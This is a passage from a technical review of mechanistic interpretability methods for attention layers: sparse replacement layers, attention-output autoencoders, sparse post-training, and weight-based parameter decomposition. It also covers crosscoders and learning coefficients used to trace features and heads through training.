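| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
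| Separate sets of QK weights | 96 | 256 |
| Units sharing each set | 64 | 128 |
| Units active at each position | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters relative to the original layer | 8 times | 8 times |

Each of Pythia's 12 original heads computes 64 numbers at every position, for a total of 768, while Lorsa represents the same output with 64. The team trained Lorsa layers to replace every attention layer in both models, using text sampled from 800 million tokens.

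In one comparison, Lorsa left 11.3 per cent of the variance in the original layer's output unexplained when its QK weights started at random, and 11.2 per cent when they started as copies of the original layer's weights. Keeping the copied weights fixed left 12.4 per cent unexplained. He and colleagues conclude that Lorsa learns something in its QK circuits that the original weights do not contain. The improvement is small, though, and a better fit to the output doesn't show that the new attention patterns are closer to the model's own, because the training loss doesn't compare the two sets of patterns.

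*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction from replacement, and the distinction also applies to attention layers. Reconstruction is how well a stand-in reproduces one layer's output, measured by unexplained variance. Replacement is how closely the whole model behaves like the original once the stand-ins are in place, measured from its final predictions. A stand-in can reproduce most of the variance in a layer's output and still lose a small part that a particular prediction depends on.

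### What the units do

To measure how interpretable the units are, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe a unit from its strongest examples and then use the description to predict the unit's behaviour on other text. They compared Lorsa units in Pythia with features from equally large SAEs, layer by layer. Lorsa scored higher in 6 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

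Many units resembled known heads but were more specialised. Some performed induction only for surnames, only in Italian or only after "and" and "with". Others moved from one item in a sequence to the next, suppressed copying of an earlier name, or attended to the marker at the start of the text, as attention sinks do.

One unit performs induction for "you". On the query side it responds to a current token such as "thank" or "with", and on the key side to a "you" that followed the same token earlier. It then raises the probability that the next token is "you". Its activation comes almost equally from two of Pythia's original heads, both induction heads. Although the unit spans two heads, it is not clearly an example of attention superposition, because each head may be computing the same thing.

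That example affects how to read the team's overall count, which doesn't distinguish duplicate heads from attention superposition. For each unit in Pythia, they found the smallest number of original heads that together accounted for more than 90 per cent of it. One head was enough for about half the units. About a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three and an eighth needed more. Elsewhere, they put the share of units spread over several heads at about 25 per cent.

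The most detailed example in Llama is the prompt "36+62=". Three units together carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more units together identify 62. One is active for numbers ending in 2, one for numbers from 55 to 99, and one for numbers from 38 to 63.

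These units are less simple than their labels suggest. The unit labeled for numbers ending in 2 responds to them in addition, but in subtraction it responds to the last digit of the smaller number, and in multiplication it responds when the second number is 2 or 12.

Sharing QK weights also makes it harder to interpret where a unit attends. All 64 units in a Pythia group have the same attention pattern, so they differ only in what they read. He and colleagues mostly plot each position's contribution to a unit's activation, which is the attention weight multiplied by the value read there. This plot can be sharp even when attention is diffuse, because a unit that reads only "you" gets almost nothing from other tokens. The plot shows which positions the unit's information came from, but the OV circuit, rather than the attention pattern, may have selected them.

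Most Lorsa units were almost never active, and SAEs trained on attention layers had the same problem. The same group identified a likely cause in August 2025, according to its software page *Language-Model-SAEs*. Attention outputs occupy relatively few of the available dimensions, so many units start training in directions that the outputs hardly use. The group proposed starting the units in directions that the outputs use more.

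### Tracing whole circuits with Lorsa

In early attempts, He and colleagues had failed to find Lorsa units that shape one another's queries or keys, as a previous-token head does for an induction head. Following such connections through a whole model also requires replacing the MLP layers. Their group, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, combined Lorsa with transcoders, which imitate MLP layers using sparse features. OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* page dates these "Complete Replacement Models" to 12 February 2026.

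*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool that draws the resulting graphs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs show attention units as separate nodes alongside the MLP features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers Lorsa layers with about 16,000 units each, 64 of which are active at a time. For each unit, the tool lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, both individually and in pairs.

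This is a form of QK attribution, applied to the Lorsa unit instead of the original head. The resulting graph explains attention, which most attribution graphs treat as fixed. However, the explanation covers only why the Lorsa unit attended to a position. To apply it to the original model, a researcher would have to show that the original heads respond to the same features, for example by removing those features from the heads' keys and checking that their attention shifts.

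### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

A less ambitious method leaves the attention layer in place and decomposes only what comes out of it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined into one long vector before the output matrix mixes them. Each SAE feature is then a direction with a separate segment for each head, and the relative lengths of the segments estimate how much each head contributes:

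share of head h in feature f = ‖d_f,h‖ / Σ_m ‖d_f,m‖

If a feature's segments have lengths 3, 1 and 0 in a layer with three heads, the shares are 75, 25 and 0 per cent.

The team trained an SAE for every layer of GPT-2 small. Between 3 and 21 features were active on average, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's output with its SAE's output preserved 76 to 99 per cent of the amount by which the layer reduced the model's loss. The researchers judged about 80 per cent of sampled features interpretable. For one layer of the larger Gemma-2B, they needed 90 active features to preserve 75 per cent of the loss reduction.

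They then examined the ten features with the largest shares for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90 per cent of the heads perform at least two unrelated tasks. Ten features per head is a small sample, and judging whether features are related is subjective. For one head, they confirmed the result without an SAE. Removing that head damaged both digit copying and web address completion more than removing any other head in its layer.

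The features also separated two induction heads that had seemed redundant. One attends strongly only when at least two preceding tokens match, while the other needs just one. The researchers took real examples with a longer match and changed the earlier token so that only one still matched. The first head's average induction score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head's remained at 0.43.

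The best-known result concerns the "Mary and John" task. Earlier research had found that the heads detecting the repeated name also pass on a positional signal, but had not determined what it represents. Kissane and colleagues zeroed the SAE features of an early induction layer one at a time and found three that mattered. All three activated on repeated names that had earlier appeared next to "and", which suggested that the signal encodes whether the name came before or after that word.

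To test this, they replaced the outputs of two attention layers at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. One set of prompts had new names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two occurrences, but kept the name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93 per cent of its preference for the correct name, on a scale where zeroing the outputs counts as 0. The other set changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model retained 43 per cent. The signal therefore depends heavily on the word "and" and hardly at all on the name's absolute position.

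This discovery helps explain a later attention pattern, because the name-mover heads depend on the signal. It doesn't explain what determined where the heads that wrote the signal attended. An output SAE receives only the sum Σ_j a_ij v_j, which is computed after the softmax. A weight of 0.5 on a value of 2 gives the same result as a weight of 1 on a value of 1, so the sum doesn't determine the pattern. Researchers can divide a feature's activation among earlier positions, but only by taking the attention weights as given. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explain the QK circuits.

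### Making the model itself sparser

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, chose to change the model instead of imitating it. They continue training a finished language model with a gate on every attention weight:

weight used = g_ij × a_ij, where g_ij is 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j) and otherwise 0

The function σ turns the product of query and key into a probability. A closed gate removes the connection completely, whereas softmax alone would leave a small weight on it. Since the gate acts after the softmax, the weights no longer have to sum to one, and a head can attend to no position. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while requiring the prediction loss to stay below a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates increases whenever the loss is under that limit.

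| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Limit on the loss after sparse training | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their limits. An increase of 0.04 in loss means the model gives the correct token about 4 per cent less probability on average. The texts for GPT-2 were 64 tokens long, so each head could connect 2,080 pairs of positions. If the percentage refers to those pairs, an average head uses about five of them in a whole text.

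The circuits for particular tasks also became smaller. Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for 90 per cent of a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. On a task where GPT-2 continues a repeated string of letters, the remaining heads in the sparse model attended a fixed distance back, as induction heads do on such a string.

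These circuits may not describe the original model. The loss limit requires the new model to predict about as well as the old one, and an additional training term keeps its predictions close to the original's, but neither constrains how the model arrives at them. In the team's small example, two models both add two-digit numbers correctly, but the ordinary one spreads information over all the positions, while the one trained with the sparsity penalty uses a few clear connections. The simpler circuit correctly describes the model trained with the penalty but would be wrong for the ordinary one.

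If several heads in the original model do the same work, sparse training may keep any one of them. The remaining head shows that one is sufficient, but not how the original model divided the work, and tracing that head through pre-training would give only part of the feature's history. The sparse circuit is still a useful hypothesis, because a researcher could look for the same connections in the original model and test whether blocking them there has the predicted effect.

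### Whether copying is one unit or hundreds

The methods differ in what they decompose. The table includes multitoken transcoders for comparison.

| Method | Describes where information moves, what moves, or both | Learns its own attention patterns | A unit may span several heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention replacement layer | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Lorsa | Both | Yes, one for each group of units | Yes |
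| Multitoken transcoder | Both | No, it mixes the original patterns | Yes |
| Attention-output SAE | What moves | No | Yes |
| Sparse post-training | Where it moves | It changes the model's own patterns | No, the units are still heads |

The multitoken transcoder describes where a feature moves, but it has no QK circuit of its own that could explain why.

In Lorsa, multitoken transcoders and attention-output SAEs, each unit is also restricted to writing along a single direction. Luger and colleagues object that this splits a behaviour such as copying, which moves many kinds of content, into many units that would make more sense as one. The results fit this objection. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "this token comes next by induction", each for a different token, and Lorsa has separate induction units for "you", "ve" and surnames. Counting these as separate mechanisms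 would miss that they apply the same rule to different content, and someone tracing them through training might record hundreds of formations where one head had learned to match and copy.

Lorsa units that share QK weights might be merged and treated as a single unit. He et al. note that such a group is almost an ordinary attention head, apart from the sparsity of its output. But the units in some groups have no clear connection in meaning. Jermyn et al. also found no natural size for such groups, in transcoders or in SAEs trained on value vectors from two layers. Any rule for merging units would therefore be partly arbitrary.

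The attention replacement layer avoids this objection because its penalty allows one head to keep a large OV circuit when the behaviour needs it, but its heads would be harder to interpret. Luger and colleagues point out that researchers have little experience interpreting units that act in many dimensions, but that the QK circuits in all of these methods already have many dimensions. They suspect that sums of heads with one-dimensional QK and OV circuits can't approximate every real head. Many attentional features might need only 2 to 6 dimensions, which would be manageable, but some might need nearly as many as a full head.

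They suggest trying the existing methods on a few early heads that researchers already understand. A good decomposition should divide the line-width head into three units, one for each of its behaviours. If the answer-selection head has one general behaviour, the decomposition should leave it as a single unit with many dimensions, which none of the three one-directional methods can do.

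## Decomposing attention weights across heads

Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weight matrices into simple parts and estimates which parts matter on each input. The parts add up to the original weights, and adding up any subset of them also gives weights that the original architecture could have. The method needs no replacement layer, which can match the original layer's output and still compute it differently.

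Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, from the company Goodfire and elsewhere, applied this idea to a whole language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. (The V comes from the middle of "adversarial", because an earlier method already had the name APD.)

### Splitting a matrix into rank-one parts

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents:

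W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix that multiplies the direction u_c by the dot product of v_c and the input x. There can be more subcomponents than the weight matrix has rows or columns, so features that share dimensions can still have separate subcomponents. A remainder matrix contains the difference between the weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents.

A second network estimates the causal importance g_c of every subcomponent at every position. An importance of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay, and 0 means that removing it should not change the model's predictions. This network reads the model's activations over the whole text. Its eight transformer layers hold about 400 million weights, many more than the 28 million that the researchers decomposed. Its estimates are therefore no easier to interpret than the model itself, but one can test them by changing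 the weights to

W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ, with m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

Here r_c can be any number from 0 to 1. If g_c is 1, the mask m_c is always 1. If g_c is 0, the mask equals r_c, so the subcomponent can be at full strength, absent or anything in between. Training combines five losses:

1. Choose the r_c at random and penalise any change in the model's predictions.
2. Choose the r_c by gradient ascent, so that they change the predictions as much as possible, and penalise that change.
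3. Penalise the total importance, so that few subcomponents count as necessary at each position.
4. Penalise subcomponents that are necessary at many positions, with a cost that grows slightly faster than the number of positions.
5. Penalise the size of the remainder matrix.

The fourth loss discourages a single rank-one matrix from combining two unrelated jobs. A subcomponent that is necessary at 8 positions has a penalty of 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4. Splitting it into two subcomponents that are necessary at 4 positions each lowers the total to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 18.6. Bushnaq and colleagues still saw signs that some subcomponents did two jobs, one when the number they read was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

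### Why the removal test is adversarial

Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unnecessary parts together would count both as unnecessary. But removing only the first lowers the logit by 3. VPD requires the predictions to hold under every combination of removals, so it must count both as necessary.

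Removing subcomponents at random can miss errors that add up. If 50 subcomponents each add 0.1 to a logit and another 50 each subtract 0.1, removing a random fraction of each typically shifts the logit by about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel. Fully removing only the 50 that add to the logit lowers it by 5, and gradient ascent can find that combination.

The requirement also rules out a decomposition that merely memorises the training texts. Such a decomposition could use a separate set of weights for each text, with an importance of 1 on that text and 0 elsewhere. It would reproduce every output but reveal nothing about the model. The requirement excludes it because switching on some of the other sets at the same time would ruin the output.

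The choice of test strongly affects which circuits researchers find. In "The princess lost her crown", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small circuit by completely removing everything else, they found one with six subcomponents that raised this probability to 0.895. When they instead removed the other subcomponents adversarially, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included adversarial removal kept 150 subcomponents, which gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under that removal.

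The six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out the parts that suppress other answers. Many circuit searches test a circuit only by removing everything outside it, so they may also miss such parts and underestimate the circuit's size. It is less clear how strict the test should be. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an adversary can exploit chance interference between parts that hardly matter in normal use, so requiring complete robustness could rule out a good explanation.

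### A test on a known circuit

Christensen and Smith (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025) had already applied an earlier version of the method, with random but not adversarial removal, to an induction circuit. Their model had two attention layers with one head each. Its input was a sequence of random tokens in which a marker appeared twice, the second time at the end, and it had to predict the token that followed the marker's first appearance.

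The decomposition recovered the standard two-step circuit. The query, key and value matrices of the first layer each needed one subcomponent, as did the query and key matrices of the second. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, with about five used at a time, probably because it has to convey which of 128 tokens to predict.

The QK circuits may look so simple because the task has only one marker. An ordinary induction head has to match many different tokens, which should take more than one direction. The experiment also can't show whether subcomponents span heads, because the model has only one head per layer.

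The decomposed model reproduced the original's predictions almost perfectly, but its attention patterns closely matched the original's only in the second layer, where the divergence was 0.002, compared with 0.385 in the first. This is probably because only one position's attention in the first layer affects the answer, so the training losses barely constrain attention at the other positions. VPD's losses also compare only final predictions, so its masked weights need not reproduce the original attention patterns.

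### How well VPD reproduces a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 stayed in use. On average, about 205 are necessary at each position.

The table compares the model's loss under different masks. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

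| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The increase of 0.3 in loss takes the model back to a level the original had reached after 8 per cent of its training. The supposedly unnecessary subcomponents therefore contribute a good deal together, even if each contributes little.

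Adversarial removal does far more damage. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. The decomposition therefore only approximately meets the goal that unnecessary parts can be removed in any combination.

VPD is better at determining how many units there are. When given between half and four times as many subcomponents, it still used between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). Transcoders trained on the same model's MLP layers used nearly all the features they were given. VPD may therefore avoid splitting one mechanism into ever more units, which attention-output SAEs did with induction features.

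### From weights to an attention pattern

Most of the attention analysis concerns the model's second layer, which is layer 1 in the paper's zero-based numbering. The layer's query matrix stacks the query matrices of its six heads, numbered 0 to 5. A query subcomponent therefore has one reading direction v for the whole layer, while its writing direction u consists of six segments, one for each head. Key subcomponents have the same structure.

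Bushnaq and colleagues first measured the length of each segment. No query or key subcomponent had all its weight in one head, and most had some in every head. They call this only weak evidence of shared computation, because weights can be present without affecting behaviour. To see what the weights do, they expanded the attention scores. Before scaling, the score that head h gives to position j from position i is

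s^h_ij = Σ_c Σ_d (x_i · v_c) (u_c^h · R_τ u_d^h) (v_d · x_j)

Here c runs over query subcomponents, d runs over key subcomponents, u^h is the segment for head h, and R_τ is the rotation that rotary embeddings apply at distance τ = i − j. The layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which make 720 pairs. The expansion resembles QK attribution, but its parts come from the weights, and it includes the effect of position, which Kamath and colleagues left out.

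Previous-token attention in this layer depends mainly on one pair, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329. The pattern arises in three steps:

1. Both subcomponents are necessary on almost every token (96.7 and 99.8 per cent), so the pair contributes to the scores on nearly any text.
2. The middle factor of the formula is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, so the pair raises the scores of recent tokens.
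3. Each head's softmax turns these scores into attention. Head 1, where the pair has the most weight, gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, and several other heads give it a smaller share.

The rotation can produce a preference for recent tokens from fixed weights. If a pair of entries in the query and the matching pair in the key turn by one radian per token and line up at a distance of 1, their contributions at distances 1, 2 and 3 are proportional to 1, 0.54 and −0.42. A real head has 64 such pairs, turning at different speeds, and the sum of their contributions can favour recent tokens without rising again at slightly longer distances.

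When the researchers removed query subcomponents one at a time, only the removal of subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, and it did so in every head that had attended to them strongly. Subtracting the contribution of the pair 316–329 from the attention scores also destroyed this attention on example prompts. The second result is more specific, because subcomponent 316 also has another role.

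Together with key subcomponent 119, it directs attention to earlier syntax boundaries. Subcomponent 119 responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and to common words such as "the" and "and". It is necessary on 16 per cent of tokens. The pair acts most strongly at longer distances, though the range differs between heads.

The third case is a detector for "it" followed by a form of "to be" or a similar verb, such as "seems". Query subcomponent 308 responds to these verbs in general but is usually necessary only if "it", "there" or "here" comes before them. On "she was", the query is strong but no key matches it. Key subcomponent 218 provides the match for "it", while key subcomponent 485 responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The detector is crude, because a verb late in the text often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

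| Head | Recent tokens | Syntax boundaries | "It" and "to be" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Some | A few tokens back | Negligible |
| 1 | Strongest | Mainly from a boundary to itself | Negligible |
| 2 | Some | Weak, very recent only | Negligible |
| 3 | Some | A smaller set, usually nearby | Strongest |
| 4 | Little or none | Many tokens back | Negligible |
| 5 | Some | A few tokens back | Weak |

The table may overstate how involved some heads are, because it relies partly on interaction strengths that the researchers standardised within each head. They argued that differences in average and scale don't matter because every head has its own softmax. They are right about the average, but scale does matter, because multiplying all the scores by a constant makes attention sharper or more diffuse. A head whose interactions are all weak could therefore look as active as one whose interactions are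 strong. The removal experiments don't have this problem, but the paper reports the clearest ones only for previous-token attention.

These pairs also help form patterns in later layers. Given "< u , v", the model has to predict ">". In layer 1, subcomponents 316, 329 and 119 help move information about "<" to the position of "v". That information appears to activate queries in layer 2 that search for an opening delimiter. Removing the relevant layer-1 outputs at "v" lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015.

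### Whether spanning heads shows superposition

Bushnaq and colleagues present this as perhaps the first satisfying decomposition of attention computations that may involve several heads. They do not claim to have found attention superposition, a term they reserve for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them across. Luger and colleagues, writing a day before the web version of the VPD paper appeared, knew of no confirmed example of it in a real language model.

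Subcomponents could span heads merely because VPD decomposes the whole layer's matrix at once. Suppose head A reads one feature and head B reads another, so that the stacked matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). One can write it as a separate part for each head, or as

½ × [rows (1, 1) and (1, 1)] + ½ × [rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)]

The weights of two attention heads can be written as a sum of two parts that each span both heads, even when the heads share no work. VPD's importance penalty usually excludes this decomposition. If the two heads' features tend to occur separately, splitting the weights by head requires one subcomponent at a time, while splitting them across heads requires two.

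The penalty has the opposite effect when both heads read the same feature. The stacked matrix then has rank one, so a single subcomponent can do the work of two and costs half as much. VPD will therefore tend to merge the two heads' weights whenever both are necessary on the same tokens, even if the heads use the feature for unrelated purposes. Subcomponent 316 is necessary almost everywhere, so splitting it by head would only add to the cost. (The method does not spread everything evenly, however, as subcomponent 308 has most of its weight in head 3.)

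The formula for the attention score in head h contains only the segments belonging to that head, so no head needs another head in the same layer to form its pattern. When a query or key subcomponent spans several heads, those heads all use it, but this can't show that they compute one pattern together.

Heads in the same layer can combine their work only by adding their outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the OV circuits of the five heads responsible for previous-token attention. These circuits overlapped about as much as random matrices would, slightly less in what they read and slightly more in what they wrote. The heads therefore seem to collect different information from the same positions. However, each head's behaviour still makes sense by itself, so this is not the kind of example that Luger and colleagues are looking for.

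A commenter on the LessWrong post *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* took Anthropic's toy models as a similar warning against inferring superposition from pieces that don't correspond to individual heads.

The value and output subcomponents are better places to look for attention superposition. These subcomponents, including the four value subcomponents most closely associated with the "it" detector, also have weight in several heads. One could keep such a subcomponent in one head, remove it from the others, and check which prediction the remaining output supports. If each head alone supported a wrong prediction but the sum of their outputs supported the right one, that would be good evidence of attention superposition.

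### Attempts on larger models

Four layers may also be too few to show whether the method works on a modern language model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) argues that the weights alone don't determine which of many possible decompositions is right. The paper's method, ASPD, ties each part of a weight matrix to an SAE-like feature of the activations, so that the part is active only when the feature is. ASPD trains the active parts to reproduce the matrix's own output, whereas VPD trains on the model's final predictions.

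Both methods were trained on one matrix in each of three models. Interpretability was measured by asking a language model to find the odd one out among five texts, four on which a part was active and one from another part. Guessing would score 0.20.

| Matrix | VPD | ASPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first MLP layer | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B, middle MLP layer | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 0.22 | 0.57 |

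VPD scored close to chance on both larger models, even when Cao and colleagues ignored its low importance values. This suggests that VPD may scale poorly, but Cao and colleagues developed a rival method, and VPD might do better with more training or different settings. The test also measures only whether a part responds to similar texts. ASPD omits VPD's removal losses because they had mixed or negative effects in the team's experiments, so its training does not require inactive parts to be removable in any combination.

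Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, into 442,368 parts. In one induction head, a query part responds to names and a key part responds to tokens that follow names. Removing this pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern. But the pair can't fully explain the pattern. The key part represents "after a name" rather than "after John", so something else must determine which name the head matches. The team chose this head because earlier work had identified its role, so the result doesn't show how often the parts span several heads.

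## Tracing groups of heads and shared features through training

Kamath, He, Bushnaq and their colleagues decomposed fully trained models. To follow a shared feature through training, a researcher has to recognise it at many checkpoints, even if its direction has changed and different heads now write it. One approach fits a single list of features to several checkpoints at once. Another studies the heads instead of features, measuring how tightly training has constrained each head's weights or identifying which data the head responds to.

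### One list of features for many checkpoints

SAEs trained separately on two checkpoints give two unrelated lists of features. A crosscoder gives one list for both. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, ran the same text through many checkpoints of a model and passed all the resulting activations to one encoder:

f = σ( Σ_t E_t x_t + b )

x_t ≈ D_t f + b_t

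Here x_t is the activation vector at checkpoint t, and E_t and D_t are the encoder and decoder for that checkpoint. The function σ sets weak activations to zero. All checkpoints share the feature activations f, but each has its own decoder vector for every feature. The length of that vector, the decoder norm, shows how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. Training penalises each feature's activation times the sum of its decoder norms across checkpoints, so the norm shrinks wherever the feature doesn't help reconstruct the activations. A feature with norms of 0, 0.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.4 at five successive checkpoints would have appeared between the second and third and begun to fade by the fifth.

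This removes two of the obstacles to measuring how heads share a feature. The crosscoder supplies the feature's direction at each checkpoint, and the norm of that direction reflects the total from all the heads. The norm therefore stays level if one head's share falls while another's rises by the same amount. A researcher could recover the shares by projecting each head's output onto the feature's direction at each checkpoint.

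The encoder that computes the shared activations also reads the later checkpoints, so an active feature doesn't prove that the early model could detect the property itself. To check this, Ge and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict whether a feature was active from one checkpoint's activations alone. The classifiers' error tended to be lower where the decoder norm was higher (average correlation −0.87), so the norm is a fairly good guide to how much of the information each checkpoint contained.

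### When the features appear

Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000, and focused on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were already present in the random starting weights. These features dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some gradually. They usually lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints.

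Ge and colleagues found two groups of features in Pythia-6.9B that bear on attention. The 230 previous-token features are each active after one particular token, whatever the current token is. Only attention can move information between positions, so when such a feature is active, some head must have attended one position back, though the feature doesn't show which head. These features arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. The 827 induction features are active on the second "A" in "A B ... A B" but not on the first. Most of these appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or about 21 to 210 billion tokens.

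That is at least ten times later than when induction heads formed in Tigges and colleagues' study, soon after 2 billion tokens, although they studied Pythia models of at most 2.8 billion parameters. The gap probably arises because a head passes the random-token test as soon as it can match and copy, while the model goes on building features for particular kinds of repeated text. One head can serve hundreds of these features. If so, the previous-token head and the matching step were both in place before most of the induction features appeared, so the features' dates can't show which of the two formed first.

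Ge and colleagues also report that most features turned sharply around step 1,000, to nearly right angles with their earlier directions, and rotated more slowly afterwards. However, the measurement covers features that were only starting to form at that step. Their earlier decoder vectors were short, and the direction of a very short vector may be mostly noise.

On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the features that supported the right verb form also changed. Features for plural nouns came first, followed by features that mark phrases such as "near the desk" and where they end. Three of these later features each had the largest effect at different times. Features, like heads, can thus exchange roles while a model keeps solving a task.

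### When a feature begins to matter

A large decoder norm shows that a feature is present, but the model may not use it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore estimated how much deleting each feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form. They call this the indirect effect, IE, and compare it across checkpoints:

share of checkpoint t = |IE_t| / Σ_s |IE_s|

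They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. To choose the checkpoints, they looked for jumps in accuracy and changes in the activations. Pythia's accuracy on subject-verb agreement, for example, rose from about 50 per cent after 128 million tokens to more than 90 per cent after 4 billion.

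At 1 billion tokens, many of Pythia's important features responded to particular words or pieces of words, such as "woman" or the ending "-ans". By 4 billion tokens, some responded to whole classes, such as plural nouns for people, and by 286 billion, others responded to prepositions and to nouns formed from verbs. Accuracy hardly changed between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, so it couldn't have shown when the later features formed. In BLOOM, features that served several languages replaced features that served only one, though Hindi and Arabic shared fewer of them.

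One feature, for the word piece "man", had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at the three Pythia checkpoints. The last two alone would suggest that it began to matter after 4 billion tokens. The shares also don't show the overall size of the effects, since effects of 1, 2 and 4 give the same shares as effects of 10, 20 and 40. And because the formula drops the sign, a feature that first harms the right answer and later supports it equally strongly looks constant. Bayazit and colleagues also estimated the effects from gradients instead of deleting each feature, and they warn that such estimates don't guarantee a causal relationship.

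Both teams trained their crosscoders on the output of whole layers, which combines contributions from many attention heads and MLPs. The results can show when a feature that attention helped produce emerged, but they don't include the queries and keys that determined where each head attended. Bayazit and colleagues leave the tracing of circuits to future work.

### How tightly the data constrain a head

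The local learning coefficient is a measure that does not require features. It comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the weights behave identically. The coefficient, λ, describes the set of weights near a trained model's whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε, the volume of this set is roughly proportional to ε^λ. If λ is 3, halving ε leaves about an eighth of the volume. A larger coefficient means that the data constrain the weights more tightly.

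| How the loss rises when one weight moves by u | Range of u with a rise below ε | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|
| u² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| u⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| Not at all | Unchanged | 0 |

The coefficient also depends on whether heads duplicate each other. Suppose two heads contribute u and v to a feature and the loss is (u + v − 1)². Each contribution has a coefficient of 1/2 when the other is fixed. If both can move, one can rise while the other falls without changing the loss, so the settings with loss below ε form a strip whose width shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/2). The joint coefficient is therefore also 1/2. Adding the two single-head coefficients would give 1 because it counts the shared constraint twice.

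Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large model. Researchers instead sample many slightly altered copies of the weights, favouring those with low loss, and compute

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the altered copies − loss of the trained model)

where nβ is a constant that sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measured the coefficient for single heads by altering one head's weights and keeping all the others fixed. Their model had two attention layers of eight heads and no MLPs. The heads' coefficients started out similar and diverged during training. When the researchers grouped the heads by the shape of these curves, without using any labels, the groups matched the types found by other means: previous-token heads, current-token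 heads, induction heads, and heads that memorise common token sequences. The researchers could not have grouped the heads as confidently from the final values alone.

The coefficient is higher for heads that memorise many sequences than for heads that follow a simple rule such as induction, so a growing coefficient doesn't mean that a head is becoming more important. The coefficient can also depend on the choice of data. The model's two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but on code one head's was clearly higher. Ablating that head mostly harmed the prediction of repeated passages with punctuation and special characters.

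Their best example of a group forming involves memorising heads in both layers. At first, each layer stored simple sequences on its own. Around the time the previous-token heads had formed, the first-layer heads began to lose some of these sequences and to supply information to the second layer. The composition scores, which measure how far one head's keys can use another's output, rose together for all the pairs of memorising heads. One second-layer head specialised in matching brackets. When the researchers replaced the first-layer heads' output with an average value, only in this head's input, the loss on nested brackets increased, starting at the point in training where they had expected the change. A search for heads that match brackets would have found the second-layer head but might well have missed the first-layer heads it had come to rely on.

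The theory assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the estimates more than their values.

### A test in a larger model

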